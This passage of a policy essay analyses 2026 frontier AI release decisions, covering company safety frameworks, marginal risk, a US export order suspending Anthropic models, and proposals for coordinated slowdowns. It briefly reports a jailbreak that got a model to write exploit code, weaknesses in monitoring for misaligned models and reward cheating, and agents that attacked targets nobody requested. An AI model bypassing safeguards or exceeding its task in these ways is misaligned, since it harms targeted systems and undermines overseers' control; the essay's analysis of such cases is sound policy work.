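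The new policy therefore gives outsiders more information, especially about internal models, but constrains Anthropic less. People can check fairly easily whether a company has installed a required protection, but it is much harder to prove that the company has misjudged the overall balance of risk and benefit.

### Why the policy did not decide the Mythos case

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". A critic can read this as an admission that the policy failed. Anthropic held the model back because of its ability to attack software, but the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Executives could have released the model to everyone without breaking a rule, and future executives might do so.

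The timing also looks bad. Version 3.0, which removed the policy's earlier references to cyber operations, took effect the day Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally. This may well be a coincidence, since a complete rewrite must have taken some time. The older policy wouldn't have required Anthropic to withhold the model either, because it listed cyber operations only as a capability the company was still assessing.

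Anthropic could have had a rule like the one in OpenAI's framework. Under that rule, a model that automates the discovery and exploitation of important software flaws reaches the "High" threshold and needs robust safeguards before release. Mythos Preview would very probably have reached that threshold.

On a more charitable reading, Anthropic did more than its policy required. The policy covers catastrophes, which Anthropic defines as the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Even a very damaging cyberattack might not meet that definition. Five days before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic also clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it.

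It is reasonable to say both that the policy had a serious gap and that the company acted cautiously anyway. But a cyber threshold might not have kept such a model from the public for longer, as OpenAI showed that summer.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the higher "Critical" threshold. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting further development at that point until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced stricter controls and paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet them. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training.

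OpenAI released the model 27 days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold and described stronger protections. OpenAI said it planned to offer its most advanced security abilities to a group of testers first, and then more widely to defenders. OpenAI had a cyber threshold but released its model broadly within a month of the warning, while the company without one had withheld a model for two months. Part of the difference may be that developers had better safeguards by September.

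### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the harm its release adds, given the other tools available. Suppose criminals with existing tools carry out 10 serious attacks a year, and two companies each have a model that would make attacks easier. The models are similar, so the second release gives criminals little that the first did not. Suppose also that one unit of benefit is worth as much as preventing one attack.

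| | Attacks a year | Harm added | Public benefit added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company releases | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First company releases | 16 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Second company also releases | 17 | 1 | 2 | +1 |

The first release does more harm than good. After that, the second company can correctly say that its own release is a net benefit. But together the two releases add 7 attacks and only 6 units of benefit, so the public would be better off with neither.

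The companies can reach this result even if neither wants to go first. If each expects the other to release its model next month, each counts only one additional attack as its own contribution, and neither takes responsibility for the other five. Each can justify its release by pointing to the other. They could avoid this by agreeing to wait, but only if each trusted the other to keep the agreement.

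A company can also misuse the idea by counting only the added risk but the full benefit. The second company's model might give its customers 4 units of benefit, but 2 of these would have come from the first company's model anyway. Subtracting 1 unit of added harm from all 4 gives a net benefit of 3 units, when the release adds only 1. Revenue also overstates the added benefit, because some of it comes from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival.

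Comparing each model with the tools of a fixed year prevents a danger from disappearing from the assessment just because other companies have released similar models. OpenAI asks how much more a model helps people make biological weapons than the tools of 2021 did, and Anthropic's biology tests use the tools of 2023 as the baseline. A fixed comparison measures how dangerous a capability is, but a company deciding on a release also needs to know what the release would change. All three companies can consider rivals' models when judging that.

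### What the frameworks allow when a rival releases

Google's rule is the most permissive. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its framework treats the risk added by Google's release as probably low. Google can consider this when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and it doesn't have to announce that it has done so.

OpenAI can require weaker safeguards only after confirming that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, that condition is easy to meet, and protection depends mainly on OpenAI's judgement of the overall risk.

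Anthropic's rules are the most demanding about procedure. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic defends going ahead by pointing to rivals, it has to publish a comparison with their models, describe the benefits of its decision and report what it has done to persuade governments to act. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if this argument plays a major role. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

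Anthropic has also committed to delaying development and release if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors can make such arguments for their own models, Anthropic has committed to matching their level of safety or waiting until it can.

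These commitments could make caution spread from one company to another, but they apply only when Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors. Companies keep their best models and many of their safeguards secret, so Anthropic will often lack that evidence. The commitments also did not apply to Mythos Preview in April, because Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the research threshold.

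### Commercial pressure in the release year

A new model is most valuable to its developer while it is better than its rivals, which may be for only a few months. The developer also knows least about the model's dangers during this time, because outsiders have had little time to look for ways around the safeguards and nobody has seen how criminals will use the model. Delaying the release would provide better evidence, but the developer would lose some of its most profitable months.

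Suppose a model would earn $500 million a month more than its developer's older models until a rival catches up in six months. Three more months of testing would cost $1.5 billion, half of what the developer could gain from its lead. If the lead lasted six years, the same delay would cost about 4% of the gain. Rapid progress therefore makes caution proportionally more expensive, even if the tests cost no more.

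Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But quarterly growth had slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and much of that will fall due whether or not it thinks its next model is safe to sell.

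On 19 November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At the end of the first day, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Investors who pay such prices expect a lot of growth, and they can sell if a delayed release makes that growth less likely.

These figures show that Anthropic has a strong motive to release models quickly, but they don't show that money has changed any particular decision. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, even though it withheld Mythos Preview for most of that time. Revenue might have grown faster if the model had been on sale, but Anthropic could evidently afford to withhold it. A company whose growth is slowing may find a similar restriction harder to accept.

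When employees told Axios in November that they feared profit would take priority over safety, OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Slower releases would be a sacrifice, but saying they could happen does not commit OpenAI to them. Outsiders would have better evidence that it puts safety first if it delayed a profitable release because a model had failed one of the requirements.

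### What Moonshot gave up in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers rarely publish how much capability they have given up for safety. Moonshot did in October, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

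Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points from one model to the next. Moonshot gave up 9.5 of those points, about a sixth of the improvement. The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in the British government's simulated attacks, so the removal did not make it safe.

The removal may have had so little effect because much of a model's skill at attacking software comes from general programming and reasoning. Removing most of the danger this way would probably make the model worse at ordinary programming too. The hacking scores also don't separate attack from defence, and some of the lost ability might have helped people test their own systems.

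Removing hazardous material from the training data has an advantage for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove refusals with fairly little effort but have to teach the model anything it never learned. For a hosted model, a classifier that blocks dangerous requests is usually a better choice, because the developer can keep the ability available to vetted defenders and adjust the block if it proves too strict.

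### How reliable the judgements are

METR assessed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the conclusion was correct, but it found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

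METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. This reassurance won't last, since each new model is more capable than the one before. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the published report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had admitted to similar problems in April. While developing Mythos Preview, it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. One of these processes checks training tasks for flaws that could reward a model for cheating. Anthropic had not measured how well this check worked, and knew that the check had missed some flawed tasks. The company did not think these errors were dangerous at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but wrote that the same standard of work would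 be insufficient for more capable models.

Anthropic also relied partly on the opinions of staff who had used the model, because many of the objective tests had become too easy for it. These opinions are useful, but the staff work for a company that gains from releasing its models.

Better tests would not settle how much risk is acceptable. In ordinary risk management, an organisation first chooses its criteria, then compares the measured risk with them. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) identify unresolved problems for frontier AI at stages including setting these criteria and deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They attribute the field's difficulties partly to a lack of stable scientific consensus and partly to new safety practices that don't fit established methods.

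The companies define serious harm inconsistently. OpenAI counts harm as severe once it reaches thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Anthropic's definition for legal compliance includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths, while its main policy addresses threats to human existence and harms of similar severity. A company could truthfully report a low risk under one definition and a high risk under another.

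The frameworks also don't give a maximum acceptable probability. By contrast, designers of large passenger aircraft have to show that a catastrophic failure of a system would occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. When Anthropic called its misalignment risk "very low" in April and "low" in July, readers could not tell whether it had doubled, risen a hundredfold or hardly changed.

A numerical limit on risk would be hard to enforce, because nobody has enough experience of AI catastrophes to calculate their probability as engineers do for failures of aircraft parts. A company that wanted to release a model could adjust its assumptions until the result fell below the limit. But publishing a rough range would at least let outsiders see which assumptions matter and compare what different companies mean by "low" risk.

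### Whether anyone measures the benefits

Developers estimate benefits much less carefully than risks. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and includes tests for weapons, cyberattacks, misalignment and many ordinary abilities. It also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. But it doesn't estimate how much the public would gain from general release or lose from waiting. A high programming score is evidence that a model could be useful, but it doesn't show how many people would use it or how much they would benefit.

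Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. If Anthropic relies on comparisons with its rivals, it can count its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research as benefits. These may be real, but they are very hard to measure, and a company that believes its own leadership makes the world safer can use them to justify almost any release. OpenAI's framework avoids weighing benefits against risks by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe risks. Taken literally, this holds a model that could cure diseases to the same standard as one that writes slightly better emails.

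A developer could roughly estimate whether delaying a release is worthwhile. Suppose a new model would save 5 million people two hours a month compared with the older model they already use, and an hour is worth $20 to them. A two-month delay would then cost the public $400 million. If the danger is a cyberattack that would do $200 billion in damage, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that attack by more than 0.2 percentage points.

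This calculation leaves out gains that are hard to quantify, such as faster medical research, and harms other than the one attack. Developers would also have a motive to exaggerate the hours saved, so someone independent should check the figures. The risk is harder to estimate, because current methods can't reliably show whether a two-month delay lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The benefit of the delay would be five times the public's loss in the first case, but only a twentieth of it in the second.

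## Restrictions by government order and by agreement

Companies can generally choose their customers, so few people dispute a developer's right to hold back its own model. A government can also order a company to withdraw a model, or merely ask it to wait, and a legislature can set conditions that every developer has to meet. Developers or states can agree among themselves to hold back, but such an agreement binds only those who join, unlike a government order, which binds even a company that disagrees with it.

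Toh and Jain consider whether developers, regulators or an independent body should decide who may use a powerful model. Developers can act quickly, but nobody independent checks their decisions. Regulators have more authority but are slow and tend to set crude limits. Toh and Jain therefore prefer an independent body that would judge models against published tests. Governments can also act quickly, however. The US government restricted Anthropic's newest models three days after their release, and critics complained about how officials had made the decision.

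### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was its new public model, and Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern.

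Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone and left its older models running. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut off all access because the letter took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking other countries would not have been enough, because the rule also covered foreigners living in the United States. Many requests also come from other companies' software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned those companies that their foreign staff might be using the models indirectly.

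The rule also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

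Anthropic said the technique had only unblocked requests within a safety margin. The company sets Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who tricks them slightly still gets nothing dangerous. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

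On 26 June the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had disabled it. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for its tests, and warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks.

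If Anthropic's tests were right, the order took a popular model away from everyone to prevent help that attackers could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but by its account, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Officials did not have two weeks of joint testing to rely on when they sent the letter. If the technique had unlocked all the model's hacking abilities, a few days' delay could have been very harmful.

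### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for the letter. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the department require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

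Both grounds were doubtful. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its export bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received neither the technology nor the source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

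The regulation on military intelligence also applies only to particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing partly that the government had exceeded its powers. Since the government has lifted the controls, a court may never decide whether it did.

### Complaints about the process

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler would not confirm this but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government assessed the risks itself.

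Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, worried that officials were making up enforcement as they went along. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that applied equally to every company. This is a good objection even if the letter was justified, because competitors can't tell from a private letter what their own models have to withstand, and voters can't tell whether officials are treating a company harshly because of its politics.

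Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the power to come from a statute and a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Dario Amodei set out such a process, based on aircraft regulation, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government could block a model that failed, but only because of those dangers, and there would be protections against political favouritism.

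A process like this also needs a standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. Under such a standard, officials would probably have asked for a repair without withdrawing the model.

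Formal testing takes time, however, and a dangerous jailbreak can spread within hours. A law could allow a brief emergency suspension that ends automatically unless the government shows its evidence to an independent reviewer. As Amodei summarizes the proposal, the government could reverse a release, but he doesn't say how quickly.

### The request to OpenAI

The White House next worried about OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and two of its offices asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release. Axios' source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

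OpenAI agreed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that OpenAI gave about 20 companies access on 26 June and that the government had approved each one. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for every customer. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the White House cleared a general release after further tests and talks, and that OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July, 13 days after the first companies got access.

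The request was loosely based on an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order directed agencies to set up a voluntary programme in which developers could show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose trusted partners for early access. Agencies had until August to create a classified process for judging models' hacking abilities, so there was no settled procedure when GPT-5.6 was ready.

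In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and should not become the long-term default. OpenAI had found that Sol, the strongest version, could identify flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on them by itself. But it admitted that tests can't cover every way of using a model, and cited this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. The request may therefore have had more effect on who got the model first than on whether OpenAI would be cautious.

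It is doubtful that the request was fully voluntary. OpenAI could have refused, but the government had just shown Anthropic what it could do to a company's models, whether or not the company cooperated. When a member of the House committee asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal". A request backed by that threat has most of the effect of an order but gives the company no decision to challenge in court.

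### What the law requires before a release

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to assess certain dangers, publish information or report accidents, but no law there makes them get approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Whether authorities can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Yes, the European Commission can restrict access to the EU market |
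| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, publish risk assessments with new models, report incidents within 15 days | No, but the state can impose fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No, but the state can impose fines |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect such models, restrict them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The EU's law is the strongest of the three, though the Commission would usually use these powers after a model is already on sale.

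In New York, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic brought in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone would hardly deter it. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

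Amodei supported the state laws as a way to gather evidence while the dangers were unclear. He thinks transparency is no longer enough. California and New York can punish a developer for hiding its risk assessment, but not for publishing an alarming one and releasing the model anyway.

### Whether a regulator could restrict a model over jobs

None of these laws clearly lets a regulator restrict a model because it would replace workers. California defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Layoffs at thousands of separate companies don't fit this definition, however much income people lose.

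The EU's broader definition includes foreseeable harm to "society as a whole", which could arguably cover sudden mass unemployment. But the code of practice that helps developers comply names four risks they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The AI Act's specific rules on employment cover software that selects or manages workers. If the Commission restricted a model to protect jobs, it would be using the law in an untested way, and the developer would almost certainly sue.

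The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The programme would test for harms that include serious damage to labour markets, but the bill sets no level of job loss at which the government could refuse a release. A second bill, from Hawley and Senator Mark Warner, would only require employers to report layoffs caused by AI.

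The government could not easily repeat its June letter for this purpose either, because both legal grounds for the letter were about national security. Amodei's proposal would explicitly rule out such a use, since the power to block a model would cover only the four dangers. So an American regulator would probably need a new law to hold back a safe model to protect office workers.

### Why one company's restraint is unstable

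Suppose two companies each earn 4 units a month from their existing models, and each has a more dangerous one ready. A company that releases its new model alone takes 3 units of business from the other. Every release also costs each company an expected 2 units, for instance through attacks on their systems or public anger at the whole industry.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 5 |
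| A releases | A gets 5, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by releasing and 4 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 0 by releasing and −1 by waiting. A is therefore 1 unit better off if it releases, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both release and get 0, although each would have got 4 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the companies' position.

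A fine of 2 units for releasing would solve the problem in this example, because waiting would then be better whatever the other company did. But a company can secretly break a promise about training or internal use. If inspectors catch only half of such breaches, the expected fine is 1 unit, the same as the gain from cheating. A rule therefore needs good inspection as well as a penalty.

Real companies sometimes hold back alone, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its training. Restraint makes commercial sense when a company would suffer most of the damage itself. If A lost 4 units instead of 2 by releasing the model, for example through lawsuits, it would do better to wait. The table applies when the damage would fall mostly on others.

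A company can also make a conditional promise. According to an article in Lawfare, Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This protects the company from losing business to a rival that keeps going, but if every company waits for proof that the others have stopped, none will stop.

### Proposals to slow down together

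*Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition in July asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI research. In September, Amodei proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

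Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. Current models do show them, so he expects that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
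2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. This step does not slow anything down by itself, but it would provide some of the inspection needed for a conditional promise. In a sequel on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the use of AI to improve AI and the general pace of progress.

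The second step may conflict with competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to sell less. An agreement to delay better products could look like a cartel. The Lawfare article argues that this legal uncertainty already discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly.

An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have developers test models for dangerous capabilities and pause if they find any. In its weakest version, only public pressure makes them do so. In others, developers agree to pause together, or one auditor tests all their models and everyone pauses if any model fails. The strictest version makes testing and pausing a legal duty, which would avoid most of the competition problem because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

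### A limit on capability

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a way to define a shared limit. Developers would promise not to pass certain levels of capability until researchers could better understand and monitor their models (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*). The measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has never seen; lower scores are better.

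GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a logarithmic version of this scale and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4, and would be 45% for a model at 0.8. Small improvements in prediction have therefore accompanied very large changes in what models can do.

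Perplexity has an advantage over ordinary benchmarks, which new models often master within months. An auditor could also measure it on secret text that no company had trained on. But developers can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions, by rewarding it for solving problems after the initial training or by giving it better tools. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous system, so the limit would have to come with direct tests of dangerous abilities.

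### The White House Accord

The closest thing to an industry agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of protection as internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

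The accord is voluntary, and its signatories called it only "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That was harsh but largely fair in September, before the accord became more specific. In early December the White House said the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

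Audits could show whether a company follows its own safety rules, but they would not make it delay a model, because none of the accord's four layers limits capability or the pace of releases. In the two-company example, the accord improves inspection but does not include the penalty.

### China and open-weight models

A slowdown by American companies gives others time to catch up. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that a moratorium would work only if every government and every company in the industry obeyed it, and that many don't want to. This is a strong argument against a complete and lasting ban but a weaker one against a short delay by the leaders, which could still be useful if their closest rivals needed a year to overtake them.

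Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how long a delay needs to be. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could do a great deal. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, and so probably requires a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate. If China refused a deal, American companies would resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

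The evidence on rivals is also a problem for Amodei's position. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro took only about five months to match Mythos 5 at attacking networks. If that is typical, the leading companies could not take even one extra year without being overtaken. But the gap may be wider for their unreleased models, and Chinese developers might progress more slowly if they had fewer new American models to learn from. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports to China while talks go on, which could preserve some of the lead but might also make China less willing to talk.

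On 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Days later, he backed a verifiable global pause. The two statements are consistent if he thinks such a pause is unlikely but worth trying for. As a first practical step, the White House has already agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

The Toda Peace Institute objects that poorer countries are unlikely to cooperate with rules that rich democracies write without them. Their cooperation matters most for open-weight models, which any country could host and no government can recall.

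### Protection for the companies already ahead

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A company in that position might want to preserve its lead, even if it is sincere about the danger.

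Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on the rule. A shared ceiling on capability would hurt the leader most, because everyone else could keep improving until they reached it. A limit on the rate of progress would preserve the leader's advantage. Expensive audits would favour all large companies over small ones. An article in Lawfare notes that Amodei wants to exempt small companies that are unlikely to build frontier models, and cites the California and New York laws as examples. This exemption would protect most start-ups, but not those trying to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI.

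Government approval of individual customers also protects incumbents. The first 20 companies to receive GPT-5.6 got it almost two weeks before their competitors, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.
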